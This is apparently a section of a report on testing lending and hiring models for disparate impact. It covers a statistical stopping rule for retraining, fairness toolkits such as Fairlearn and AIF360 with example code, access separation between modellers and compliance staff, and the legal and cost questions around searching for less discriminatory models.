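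To bound V, imagine a gambler who bets that no model will land in the best θ (theta) share of the scale, such as the best 2%. Each model that lands outside this share multiplies the stake by 1 ÷ (1 − θ), and the first to land inside it wipes the stake out. The bet is fair, because the stake grows by exactly enough to make up for the risk of losing it. The gambler doesn't know which θ to bet on, so spreads a stake of 1 evenly over all values from 0 to 1. After t models, only the bets with θ below V survive, and the gambler's wealth is:

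∫₀^V (1 − θ)^(−t) dθ = [(1 − V)^(−(t−1)) − 1] ÷ (t − 1)

In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times the stake is at most δ (delta), a result known as Ville's inequality. Setting the wealth equal to 1/δ and solving for V gives the ceiling, for t of at least 2:

ceiling on the chance = 1 − [(t − 1) ÷ δ + 1]^(−1/(t−1))

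With probability at least 1 − δ, V stays below this ceiling throughout the search. The developer can therefore check the results after every model and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. The developer stops when u times the ceiling is at or below the cost-benefit ratio.

Suppose the best gap so far is 5 points and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error:

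| Models trained | Ceiling on the chance that the next one is better | Ceiling on the expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 2.06 |
| 61 | 11% | 0.56 |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.37 |
| 501 | 1.8% | 0.09 |

With a cost-benefit ratio of 0.1 points, the lender would stop after about 450 models. The 11% ceiling is cautious, since on average the chance that the 62nd model is the best so far is 1 in 62, or 1.6%. The ceiling is higher because it allows for unlucky searches and repeated looks at the results.

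A developer willing to make stronger assumptions can stop sooner. If larger improvements are no more common than smaller ones, the average improvement is at most half the largest possible improvement, or u ÷ 2, which halves the ceiling on the gain. If the developer is sure that no model of this kind can have a gap below 3 points, the improvement from a 5-point gap can't exceed 2 points. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the average improvement from the results, but the extra uncertainty raised the ceiling slightly.

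They tested the rule on Adult, census data about employment in Alabama, and New York mortgage applications from 2017. They treated each full data set as the whole population, so they knew every model's true gap between white and non-white people. They drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models per sample for each of three model types, repeating this 45 times. The rule usually stopped tens of models later than a developer with perfect information would have, and the delay was longer on the mortgage data and with logistic regression.

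The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The lowest-disparity model was therefore only slightly less accurate in most cases, although for random forests on the mortgage data the loss might be about 5%. But the 20-point spread is between the extremes of a huge number of models. In eight of the nine combinations of data and model type, the standard deviation of the gap was only 1 to 2 points, so a lender that retrains a few dozen times should expect a much smaller reduction in the gap.

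The guarantee is less secure than the derivation suggests, because the developer sees measured gaps, not true ones. The true gain from another model equals the measured gain, plus the amount by which measurement understates the current best model's gap, minus the amount by which it understates the next best model's gap. The ceiling therefore covers the true gain only if the understatement doesn't shrink as the search continues. Hays and colleagues describe this condition correctly in words, and it holds when true gaps and errors both follow bell curves. But the inequality they print and use in the proof is reversed, so the proof as written doesn't establish the guarantee for measured gaps.

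In their experiments with true gaps, the ceiling failed fewer than ten times in all the simulated searches. With measured gaps, it should have failed in at most 5% of searches, but on the Alabama data it failed in 16% to 38%, and in up to 48% when they trained with a fairness constraint. On the mortgage data it almost never failed. They attribute the failures to drawing from a fixed pool of 5,000 models, which makes the understatement vary erratically, and expect the rule to do better in real use. Until someone shows this on a lender's own models, the lender should treat the rule as a guide to when further retraining is pointless, and still check the chosen model on held-out data.

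The rule also assumes that each model is an independent draw from one fixed procedure, so it doesn't cover a developer who changes the procedure after seeing the results, which is how most development works. Real lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to vary less, so reseeding would help less.

The rule can still help a lender show a court or its own compliance staff that it had a reason to stop. It can also expose a token search, since a lender that stopped after 11 models could not rule out that the next one would gain another 2 points. Finally, it can show that a firm searched within the wrong type of model. On the mortgage data, logistic regression had an average gap of 30.0 points, while gradient-boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, had a gap of 19.4 points and were more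 accurate. Switching to the trees reduced the average gap by about 11 points, an improvement that retraining the logistic regression thousands of times would rarely have found.

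## Software that computes the measures

A developer who measures selection rates after every training run needs code that counts the same way each time. Free libraries can do this, and the large cloud companies build similar measures into their services. But some tools use the same name for different calculations, and some haven't had a new release in more than two years.

### The available toolkits

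Fairlearn, a Python library that began at Microsoft, calculates any chosen measure separately for each group. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM researchers published in 2018, is a larger collection of measures and algorithms for reducing disparities. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, audits a table of decisions and can produce a PDF report. SolasAI's library comes from consultants who worked on fair lending and employment cases. SageMaker Clarify is part of Amazon's cloud service for building models, and Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* explains Clarify's measures.

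| Tool | What it takes in | What it reports | Licence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Decisions, true outcomes and a group label for each person | Measures by group, the largest gap and the smallest ratio | MIT | Version 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| AIF360 | Decisions or outcomes, with one group marked as privileged | Ratios and differences in selection and error rates | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.6.1, April 2024 |
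| Aequitas | One table with scores, outcomes and group columns | Selection and error rates by group, compared with a reference group | MIT | Version 1.0.0, January 2024 |
| SolasAI | Decisions or scores, with one column per group | Impact ratio, standardised mean difference, odds ratio and error rates, with significance tests | Non-standard | Last recorded code change April 2024 |
| SageMaker Clarify | Recorded outcomes, the model's decisions and a group column | 13 measures of a trained model | Amazon's service terms | Runs on Amazon's cloud |

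Fairlearn has had three releases since December 2024, while AIF360 has had none (piwheels, *fairlearn* and *aif360*). AIF360 had only two code changes in a year, although users still downloaded it more than 21,000 times a month (Ecosyste.ms, *aif360*). The latest version of Aequitas dates from January 2024 (Snyk, *aequitas*). Ecosyste.ms lists SolasAI's licence only as "other", so a company should read the terms before relying on the library.

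An old library can still compute the ratio of two rates correctly, but its errors may go unfixed and it may not be adapted to newer software. AIF360's instructions cover Python only up to version 3.11 and include a warning that its required packages may conflict with other projects. Fairlearn's latest version added support for Python 3.13, and its v0.12.0 release fixed an error in confidence intervals that occurred when some group labels were missing.

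Google's Fairness Indicators suits teams that build models with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. It reports rates by group at several score cut-offs, which helps before the final cut-off is chosen. SolasAI similarly calculates the impact ratio for each tenth of the score range.

### One check on the invented lender

This Fairlearn code rebuilds the lender's 8,000 decisions and measures them:

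```python
import numpy as np
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, selection_rate

group = np.array(["reference"] * 6000 + ["protected"] * 2000)
approved = np.array([1] * 3000 + [0] * 3000 + [1] * 760 + [0] * 1240)

result = MetricFrame(
    metrics=selection_rate,
    y_true=approved,             # required, but has no effect here
    y_pred=approved,
    sensitive_features=group,
    n_boot=1000,
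    ci_quantiles=[0.025, 0.975],
    random_state=1,
)
print(result.by_group)           # protected 0.38, reference 0.50
print(result.ratio())            # 0.76
print(result.ratio_ci())         # close to 0.71 and 0.81
```

Fairlearn requires true outcomes because some of its measures, such as true-positive rates, depend on them. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that selection rates do not, so the lender can pass its decisions as both the true outcomes and the predictions.

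The last three settings turn on bootstrapping, with 1,000 redraws, to estimate a 95% interval. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* states that around 100 redraws can give reasonable estimates. With 100, though, each end of a 95% interval would depend on only two or three redraws, and running 1,000 takes little more time for a calculation this simple.

### Running the check after every training run

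The developer can turn the check into a function and make the training script call it as its last step:

```python
import json

def check_run(run_id, scores, group, loans=3760, trigger=0.90):
    cutoff = np.sort(scores)[-loans]
    approved = (scores >= cutoff).astype(int)
    rates = MetricFrame(metrics=selection_rate, y_true=approved,
                        y_pred=approved, sensitive_features=group).by_group
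    p, r = rates["protected"], rates["reference"]
    q = approved.mean()
    n_p, n_r = (group == "protected").sum(), (group == "reference").sum()
    z = (r - p) / np.sqrt(q * (1 - q) * (1 / n_p + 1 / n_r))
    flag = min(p / r, r / p) < trigger and abs(z) > 2
    record = {"run": run_id, "cutoff": float(cutoff),
              "ratio": round(float(p / r), 3), "z": round(float(z), 1),
              "investigate": bool(flag)}
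    with open("disparity_log.jsonl", "a") as log:
        log.write(json.dumps(record) + "\n")
    return record
```

The function finds the cut-off that approves 3,760 people, so nobody mistakes a shift in everyone's scores for a change in disparity. If several applicants tie at the cut-off, it approves slightly more. It then adds one line to a log. For the baseline, that line records a ratio of 0.76, a z of 9.3 and a flag to investigate. For candidate C in the earlier comparison, it would record a ratio of 0.83, a z of 6.6 and the same flag. The lender should add the code and data versions to each line, because otherwise nobody can rebuild the model that produced a given ratio.

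A flag should open a task for someone to investigate and block the model's release, but it should not stop training, because a hard limit encourages the team to keep adjusting until a model passes. The function should run on the development sample and never on the held-back set. Each line in the log also counts as one more candidate, and the lender needs the total to correct the selected model's confidence interval.

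The lender should also test the check itself. Before installing a new version of a library, it can run the first block of code and confirm that the answer is still 0.76.

### One name, several calculations

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify and Fiddler's model-monitoring software both report a figure called "disparate impact". Clarify divides the disfavoured group's selection rate by the favoured group's, so its figure can exceed 1. Fiddler always divides the smaller rate by the larger, so its figure is at most 1.

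The two agree on the baseline. But suppose a developer overcorrects, and a candidate model approves 1,140 of the 2,000 protected-group applicants (57%) and 2,620 of the 6,000 in the reference group (44%).

| Tool | Calculation | Baseline | Overcorrected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Clarify, AIF360 | Disfavoured group's rate ÷ favoured group's rate | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Fiddler, Fairlearn | Smaller rate ÷ larger rate | 0.76 | 0.77 |

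Fiddler's measure gives the two models almost identical values, although the disparity has reversed. The candidate passes a trigger level of 0.80 on Amazon's measure, although reference-group applicants now get loans only 0.77 times as often as protected-group applicants. A developer who uses Amazon's measure therefore also needs an upper limit, such as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80). The function above logs the ratio with its direction but tests for a disparity in both directions.

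Other documentation is also inconsistent about "disparate impact". *Demographic parity*, a help page for the R package yardstick, gives the term as another name for the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates. On that measure the baseline scores 0.12, and 0 means parity. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* (2025) gives 0.0 as the best possible score, yet its example describes a ratio of 80%. IBM's *Disparate impact in Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* (2023) shows the usual ratio of rates, for which the best score is 1. Amazon's example rounds 0.5 ÷ 0.6 to 0.8 instead of 0.83, which matters to anyone whose trigger level is 0.80.

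The tools differ even more when there are three or more groups. Suppose the lender approves 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 460 of 1,000 Hispanic applicants, who together make up its 2,000 protected-group applicants.

| Tool | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Everyone outside the privileged group, combined, against that group | 0.76 |
| Fairlearn | Lowest rate against highest | 0.60 |
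| SolasAI | Each group against its reference group | 0.60 Black, 0.92 Hispanic |
| Oracle's AutoMLx | Each group against everyone else | 0.61 Black, 0.98 Hispanic |

When a developer tests two protected groups together, AIF360 reports one figure for both, which doesn't show the gap between them. Testing one group at a time gives separate figures. Fairlearn's ratio reflects the group with the lowest selection rate but doesn't identify it, so the developer also has to print each group's rate.

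Two of Aequitas's metric names are easy to confuse. "Predicted prevalence" is the selection rate, while "predicted positive rate" is the share of all selected people who belong to the group. For the lender's protected group, predicted prevalence is 38% and the predicted positive rate is 20%. Comparing predicted positive rates across groups would give a ratio of 0.25 (760 ÷ 3,000), because the reference group is three times as large.

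### Inputs that produce a wrong answer without an error

Lenders often train models to predict default, so an output of 1 may mean refusal. Fairlearn and AIF360 treat 1 as the favourable result unless the developer changes the setting. If the lender forgot to change it, Fairlearn would compare refusal rates of 50% and 62% and report a ratio of 0.81, so a baseline that should fail the four-fifths test would pass.

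AIF360 also treats the group labeled 1 as privileged by default. A lender that used 1 for its protected group and kept the default would get 0.50 ÷ 0.38, or 1.32, which also passes a test that flags only ratios below 0.80.

TorchMetrics, a library for neural networks, can miscount approvals when given raw credit scores. According to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, its fairness measure treats decimal inputs outside the range from 0 to 1 as untransformed model output, converts them to probabilities and applies its own threshold. A credit score of 596 or 620 becomes a probability of practically 1, so the tool would count every applicant as approved and report a ratio of 1.00. Passing decisions instead of scores avoids this.

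### Defaults that affect the result

**Trigger levels.** SolasAI's documentation uses a trigger of 0.80 in its example, while its introductory page uses 0.90. A developer who copies either example unintentionally sets their company's trigger level. A ratio of 0.84 would be flagged for review at 0.90 but not at 0.80. Aequitas uses 0.8 in its sample run. Fiddler tells users that the four-fifths rule requires a ratio above 80%, although US courts treat the figure as a rule of thumb, not as conclusive.

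Fairlearn sets no trigger level, so a lender that uses it has to choose its own. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* argues that the four-fifths rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and can create "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability".

SolasAI flags a disparity only if it is statistically significant and passes the trigger. Users can also require a minimum gap in percentage points. In the documentation's example, 1% of Black applicants and 2.5% of white applicants receive offers, a ratio of 0.40, but the tool doesn't flag the 1.5-point gap because the minimum is two points. The minimum suits decisions that select a large share of people, but it could hide nearly every disparity in a hiring process that accepts one applicant in 50.

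**Reference groups.** Aequitas compares every group with the largest one by default. Its sample data cover 7,214 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and the largest racial group, and so the default reference, is African-American, with 3,696 people. A lender in an area where most applicants belong to the protected group would get an inverted ratio, with the protected group's selection rate as the denominator, unless it changed this setting.

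Sample weights let some people count for more than others, for example when a lender wants a purchased credit bureau sample to match its own applicants. SolasAI, AIF360 and Fairlearn all accept them. In Fairlearn, a developer who calculates several measures at once has to supply the weights for each one, or any measure without them will be unweighted.

Fairlearn requires a definite group label for each person and doesn't accept decimal numbers as labels, so a lender with BISG probabilities of group membership has to assign each applicant to a group first. SolasAI accepts the probabilities, one column per group. Its developers say this is an advantage because treating a 75% probability as a yes loses information.

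This advantage doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the earlier BISG example, weighting by probability gave a ratio further from the true one than assigning everyone to their most likely group did. Fairlearn users can imitate weighting by entering each applicant once per group, with the probabilities as weights. They should then leave bootstrapping off, because Fairlearn would resample rows instead of people and the confidence intervals would be wrong.

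SolasAI allows blanks in the group columns and reports the percentage missing. In an older version of AIF360, 0.2.3, the main data format stops with an error if any value in the table is missing, which pushes developers to delete those people or guess their missing values. Labelling people whose group is missing as "unknown" is safer because it keeps them in the data, but Fairlearn then treats "unknown" as a group. If the lender approved 300 of 1,000 such applicants, Fairlearn's overall ratio would drop to 0.60, although the ratio between the two known groups would still be 0.76.

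If the privileged group has no approvals, AIF360 returns 0 with a warning. Zero normally means the worst possible disparity against the other group, so an automatic check that ignored warnings would report a disparity against the wrong group.

Fairlearn doesn't calculate confidence intervals by default. Its ratio can't exceed 1, so the ratio's interval can't extend to both sides of parity, even when the groups' true rates are equal. The interval for the protected group's rate divided by the reference group's rate is better for judging whether parity is plausible. SolasAI reports significance tests, using Fisher's exact test or a chi-squared test depending on sample size.

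### How people use the tools

Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked people who build models at companies to think aloud while they learned and used fairness toolkits, then ran an anonymous survey to see how widely the findings held. They concluded that the toolkits should do more to help people fit the results to their own setting, explain them, and work on them with colleagues. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, apparently describes the same interviews, with 11 participants, and reports that beginners struggled and wanted teaching material inside the tools.

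The review also covers interviews with 20 practitioners about toolkits including Fairness Indicators and Aequitas. The practitioners needed tools that worked with more kinds of models and fitted more easily into their existing work. A team that finds a tool awkward is unlikely to run it after every training run. Interviews with so few people can identify problems but can't show how common they are.

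*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined public software projects that call fairness libraries and found that many project owners were learning how the libraries work. It recommends better support for troubleshooting. Public projects are limited evidence about banks, which keep their code private, but the study suggests that download counts overstate how often people use these tools on real decisions.

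People may also misunderstand the results. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), researchers recruited people online and gave them a dashboard with four fairness measures and synthetic data. Participants' confidence didn't match how well they understood the measures. The study used a single session in which nothing depended on the answers, and some participants rushed. Staff who use a dashboard every week might do better, and the researchers call for long-term studies of users in real workplaces. A lender could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by showing the two approval counts beside every ratio.

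### What toolkits assume and what lenders face

Most toolkits take as input a table that lists each person's group. US lenders rarely have this information outside mortgage lending. Lenders also need to test several groups at once, but AIF360's ratio divides people into the privileged group and everyone else.

The libraries also omit some of the measures lenders use. Third-party specialists told Black and colleagues that disparate impact testing in lending relied on impact ratios, standardised mean differences and marginal effects. SolasAI's documentation covers the first two, and its software makes controlled comparisons by dividing applicants into segments. Lenders need a general statistics package to compute marginal effects.

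To compute error rates, Aequitas and Fairlearn need a true outcome for everyone, but a lender has none for the applicants it refused. If it enters only the people it approved, the tools will produce true-positive rates that are far too high, with no sign that the refused applicants are missing. The lender should either add estimated outcomes for refused applicants and label the results as estimates, or leave the error rates out.

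Several toolkits can change decisions as well as measure disparities. Aequitas, for example, can set a separate score threshold for each group. For a US lender or employer that would be disparate treatment, and the software can't determine which country's law applies. Lenders also hesitate to use group data in training, and one interviewee told Black and colleagues that regulators "haven't fully signed off on" many of the newer methods. A company can avoid using correction methods by accident if it installs only the measuring parts of a toolkit in its training pipeline or disables the correction methods there.

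The libraries are designed for users who are allowed to see the group data, but at many lenders the modellers are not. One institution in the interview study gave its modellers an automatic estimator that returned disparity results without revealing anyone's race, and limited how many times they could run it. The function above could work the same way if it ran on a separate server that held the group labels and accepted only scores.

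## Who runs the tests and who may see the results

Many US lenders keep the people who build a model apart from the people who test it for disparities. Banks call the business staff, including modellers, the first line of defence against risk, and the compliance staff who check their work the second line. Only the second line holds the demographic data, which for most loans are BISG estimates. At some lenders, first-line staff are not allowed to see the test results either.

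Regulators examine lenders confidentially, so outsiders know about this arrangement mainly from the 35 interviews that Black and colleagues held with lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors. The researchers didn't speak to staff at smaller institutions or to state regulators, and they finished collecting data before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B.

### What the separation prevents and what it costs

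One engineer gave the usual reason for keeping race and ethnicity data from modellers, which is to keep it out of the models. Modellers who never hold the data can't build a feature from it, and the lender can tell a court that they didn't know any applicant's race. A separate team is also less tempted to keep adjusting a model until the test sample gives a flattering ratio. But modellers who can see surnames and addresses can still estimate race without help from the second line, because BISG uses published census tables.

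Withholding the results mainly hurts the modellers. Another engineer said that when a disparity test went badly, they would "just be told to change the model" and would not know how, because they couldn't see the analysis. If the invented lender's modellers saw only accuracy, they would submit model E, which has the highest AUC, and wait while the testers found a ratio of 0.77. They would not learn that the new hyperparameters in model C had narrowed the gap much more, so they couldn't build on that change in the next round.

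The separation also takes up staff time. A lawyer said it takes a long time to explain a model to another team well enough for them to test it, and a consultant said the arrangement needs "two complete new model teams". Several interviewees were deeply frustrated, and one engineer left a company partly because its compliance staff would barely discuss the subject. Interviewees thought the separation had been more workable when models were small and easy to rebuild.

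### One team, or an automatic estimator

Some lenders now let a single team build the most accurate model it can, "draw a line", and only then test it for disparities. A consultant described a similar trend, in which firms name people within the first line to do the disparity work. The testers then already understand the model. But it is hard to keep building and testing separate after the first iteration, because the team starts the second one knowing how the first model treated each group.

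One institution gave its modellers an automatic estimator that returns only basic disparity figures. The institution limits the number of runs because somebody could run 150 versions and use the results as what its lawyer called a "backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

A third firm automated the search with a program that varied features and hyperparameters. The program used the measured disparity only to score each finished model and choose what to try next. The firm's legal and compliance staff accepted this because the group data was never used to train any individual model.

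### How repeated runs reveal people's groups

Suppose the invented lender puts its logging function on a server that only the testers control. A modeller sends 8,000 scores, and the server approves the top 3,760 and returns the impact ratio to three decimal places. The modeller can then work out applicants' groups as follows:

1. The modeller sends the baseline's scores and gets 0.760.
2. The modeller sends them again with one refused applicant, A, and one approved applicant, B, trading places. If the ratio rises to 0.761, A must belong to the protected group and B to the reference group, because the approvals are now 761 of 2,000 and 2,999 of 6,000. A ratio of 0.759 would mean the reverse. If it stays at 0.760, A and B belong to the same group, and the modeller tries another pair.
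3. The modeller keeps B out and puts every other refused applicant in A's place, one at a time. A result of 0.761 means that the newcomer belongs to the protected group, and 0.760 means the reference group.
4. The modeller then keeps A in and removes each approved applicant in turn. Here 0.761 means that the person removed belongs to the reference group, and 0.760 means the protected group.

After about 8,000 runs the modeller knows everyone's group. Few people would do that many runs, but learning about neighbourhoods takes far fewer. Suppose the modeller moves 100 refused applicants from one neighbourhood above the cut-off, in place of 100 people already identified as reference group. The ratio will be 0.850 if 70 of the applicants moved up belong to the protected group and 0.773 if 10 do. One run per neighbourhood therefore gives its racial make-up, which is enough to design a feature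 that stands in for race. A team that keeps every change that raises the ratio may end up with such a feature without intending to.

Rounding the ratio to two decimal places doesn't stop a modeller from working out an applicant's group. The modeller can swap applicants until the true ratio is just under 0.765, so that one more protected-group approval changes the displayed figure from 0.76 to 0.77. It helps more if testers accept only trained models, so that nobody can change a chosen applicant's decision by hand, and cap the number of runs. A cap also limits D-hacking, but a tight one stops legitimate searches, which may take hundreds of runs. The testers can avoid most of this conflict by running the whole search on their side and returning only the chosen model.

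### Whether choosing a model by its selection rates is disparate treatment

Lenders restrict access because they fear that using group data to choose a model is disparate treatment. Courts have not given a clear answer.

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many such choices are not discrimination. The law doesn't forbid awareness of race. Employers lawfully collect demographic data, and courts have allowed them to recruit in ways that broaden the pool of applicants. A developer who removes an unnecessary obstacle has not preferred one person to another. Every model results from choices about data, target and method, so there is no single correct model from which the fairer one departs. A person who would have got a loan under another version was therefore not entitled to it. On this view, whether a method is lawful depends on when and how it uses race. Repairing unrepresentative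 data or reconsidering the target raises no special problem, while some other methods are probably unlawful, and feeding race into the model when it scores new people is a grey area.

Other scholars, including Bent (2020) in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, have treated race-aware algorithms as a form of affirmative action. This approach is riskier for a firm, because the firm concedes that its method needs special justification and must then meet a demanding standard.

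The argument that no baseline exists is strongest early in development. Once the lender has a finished model, it can count who would gain or lose from switching to another, as it did when candidate C approved 52 fewer reference-group applicants. The draw-a-line arrangement, which firms adopted out of legal caution, produces a finished model that serves as this baseline. A team that compares selection rates at every iteration has a less settled model to use as one.

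Many firms take the much more cautious view that protected-class information should play no part in building a model. A lawyer in the interview study said people in the industry didn't think they could factor demographics into model building, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading and found that it leaves many firms with few options beyond dropping one feature at a time.

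Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The Supreme Court objected that discarding the exam results upset the legitimate expectations of candidates who had studied for and taken the exam. The majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. It described without objection how the company that wrote the exam had deliberately over-sampled minority firefighters when studying the job, to keep the exam from favouring white candidates. On that reasoning, choosing between models before launch is legally safer than rescoring people who have already received an answer.

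The Supreme Court's 2023 admissions ruling, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, doesn't directly cover a private lender that compares race-blind models, so it matters mostly as a sign of the Court's direction. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) cites it as evidence of the difficulties facing disparate impact law.

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case, applied the strictest constitutional review where race "played a role" in a government decision. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes those words and makes its own addition of decisions made "at the behest of a government actor", which would bring in private employers that act under pressure from a statute. To support its strict view of race-neutral actions, the office also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions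 policy.

The office also wants the Supreme Court to update *Griggs*, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points out, so part of its position depends on a change the Court has not made. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have replied that the office mischaracterises how disparate impact claims work and misreads Title VII, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The pending Montgomery County schools case may show how far the Court would go.

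Lenders have also lost some room to use group data openly. Special-purpose credit programmes let lenders direct credit to groups that have had trouble getting it, and the CFPB's 2026 rule places new prohibitions and conditions on them, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In employment, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises companies to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions. A firm that follows the strictest reading would still measure disparities but would keep the results from anyone choosing a model, so the measurements would have little effect.

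### What the record contains and who decides

When a lender wants to launch a model that has failed its disparity test, staff usually write a business justification memo for the regulator. A consultant told Black and colleagues that the memo describes the model, lists its variables, and reports its performance and test results. It also states whether the search for a less discriminatory algorithm found a viable one and, if so, why the lender did or didn't adopt it.

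These memos vary widely in quality. Some rest on a projected loss of profit, or on the claim that the model follows common industry practice, without any search for alternatives. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions mainly want a "credible performance" of searching.

The compliance team writes much of this record but doesn't decide which model to launch. One engineer called the fair lending team "a legal advisor" whose advice an executive can refuse. An executive who decides that an alternative isn't worth its cost can launch the original model but has to "bet the entire legal risk" on it. A bank lawyer said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Compliance staff sometimes resort to persuasion, and one lawyer would ask colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the firm was doing.

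An executive who rejects an alternative model takes less risk now than when the researchers held their interviews. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB stated in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. A lender can encourage more careful decisions by requiring any executive who rejects an alternative to sign a written explanation that includes the number of approvals at stake.

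### How the record can help or hurt

A thorough record mostly helps a company in an examination, but its effect in a lawsuit is less predictable. Plaintiffs who must produce a less discriminatory alternative rarely have the data to find one, and Kim and Eisler argue that this lack of information, more than any weakness in the law, explains why so few challenges to algorithms succeed. A company's own log can supply that data. The log can also affect many people at once, since the federal court in the Workday case called the company's screening system a "unified policy" when it let a nationwide group claim go forward.

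A rejected applicant from the reference group could also use the log to argue that the hypothetical lender chose its model for a racial purpose.

| Entry in the lender's record | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chose C, which approves 52 more protected-group applicants with an AUC only 0.001 lower | The lender adopted a better alternative when it found one | A refused reference-group applicant cites it as evidence of a racial purpose |
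| Rejected D, whose AUC of 0.765 was below the minimum of 0.772 | The lender applied a tolerance it had set in advance | The lender knew of a model with a ratio of 0.90 and refused it |
| Tried five candidates in the first round | A reader can judge how much of the gain may be luck | The search looks like a token effort |

Careful wording can't remove these risks, because the test results are evidence of what the lender knew. It is safer for the team to write down the business reason for each choice when they make it.

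Lawyers sometimes direct the testing so that the company can claim legal privilege over the results, but the company may have to give up that privilege to use the results in its defence. Regulation B has its own privilege for voluntary self-tests, which covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. Analysing existing loan files doesn't qualify, so this privilege gives little protection to the disparity testing described here.

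Some lenders don't test. A lawyer at one said the lender generally saw no real value in statistical testing of ordinary models built on credit data, partly because it wouldn't know what to change. Such a lender has no awkward test records to hand over, but it can't show that it looked for a better model. A plaintiff's expert who obtains its scores in a lawsuit can still run the test. The law firm AGG, in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, advises employers to keep documenting the business need for their tests and screening practices. A later administration could withdraw the Justice Department's opinion, as Kim and Eisler note, and its examiners might then ask for records from 2026.

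## What routine testing costs

The two sides in the dispute over the burden of testing are mostly describing different tasks. Black and colleagues, in their paper on the duty to search, call it fairly easy and "not burdensome" to compare disparities while developers are already comparing models for accuracy. The consultant Richard Pace, quoted by Hays and colleagues, was writing about the search for a better model when he complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Both can be right, because a lender can count approvals by group with almost no effort and then spend months deciding what to do about the result.

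The law gives little guidance on how much spending is enough. The federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, then said in 2023 that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more. The appeals court that required employers in the 1970s to rule out alternatives also held that avoiding administrative expense can't justify an otherwise unlawful practice. Later courts have rejected costly alternatives, especially when nobody could show that they would reduce the disparity.

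Black and colleagues propose measuring a firm's effort against best practice, including what its competitors spend. That would expose a firm that does much less than its rivals, but it would not help if the whole industry cut back together, which lenders now have more reason to do.

### Computing

Computing is the cheapest part of the work. In the experiments behind the stopping rule for retraining, Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models, using 137 days and 17 hours of processor time. Renting similar servers from Amazon cost about five cents an hour per processor, so the bill would have been about $165, or $0.00004 per model. They finished in a little over three days by running many processors at once.

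Each of those models took about three seconds, because it was trained on part of a sample of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have far more records, with tens to thousands of features. Hays and colleagues say their equipment couldn't have handled the same experiments on much larger data sets.

Suppose a large lender has a million records, about 300 times as many as the sample, and 50 times as many features. If training time grows in proportion to both, each model would take roughly 15,000 times as long to train, or 12.5 hours of processor time, which costs 62.5 cents at five cents an hour.

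| What the large lender trains | Trainings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 candidates | 500 | $310 |
| The same, each tested on five splits of the data | 2,500 | $1,560 |
| The same, with 20 hyperparameter settings tried for each | 50,000 | $31,250 |

Computing therefore becomes expensive only when the lender runs one kind of search inside another, for example by retuning the model for every combination of features. Even at ten times the server price, the search in the top row would cost about $3,100. The lender would also have spent much of this anyway to improve accuracy.

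Black and colleagues suggest ways to keep the rest small, mainly by deciding in advance what to explore. For instance, a firm could try only the types of model it already uses, or a few that take about as long to train as the baseline. Some models can also learn from new records without full retraining.

Low computing costs make it hard to defend stopping early on grounds of expense. Hays and colleagues point out that an outsider can infer from a firm's stopping point how it weighs a smaller disparity against the cost of training. Suppose the large lender stops when one more model would cost 62.5 cents and is expected to narrow the selection-rate gap by 0.05 percentage points. The lender then values a full percentage point, which is 20 loans in a protected group of 2,000 applicants, at no more than $12.50.

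A firm can also train too many models. If it trains a million when a hundred would have gained nearly as much, it can show a regulator a large number, but Hays and colleagues note that the regulator might conclude the firm had put its effort in the wrong place. New data or a different target might have achieved more.

Employers that screen applicants with a prompted language model pay to rerun the test résumés after every prompt edit, but not to train the model. Their computing bill therefore depends on how many résumés they test and how often they change the prompt.

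### Staff time and official estimates

When the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, lower costs were one of the benefits it expected. It listed the time lenders might save on building, testing, validating and auditing models for disparate impact, documenting business necessity, evaluating alternatives, preparing for examinations and training staff. But it gave no total and said it knew of no data that would support a reliable estimate.

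The dollar figures in the rule estimate what a lender would pay once to adapt to it by updating policies and retraining staff, not the cost of testing. The CFPB puts the upper bound at $5,600 to $9,600, depending on the lender, and expects a figure near $7,667. It says the change in the effects test doesn't require lenders to do anything.

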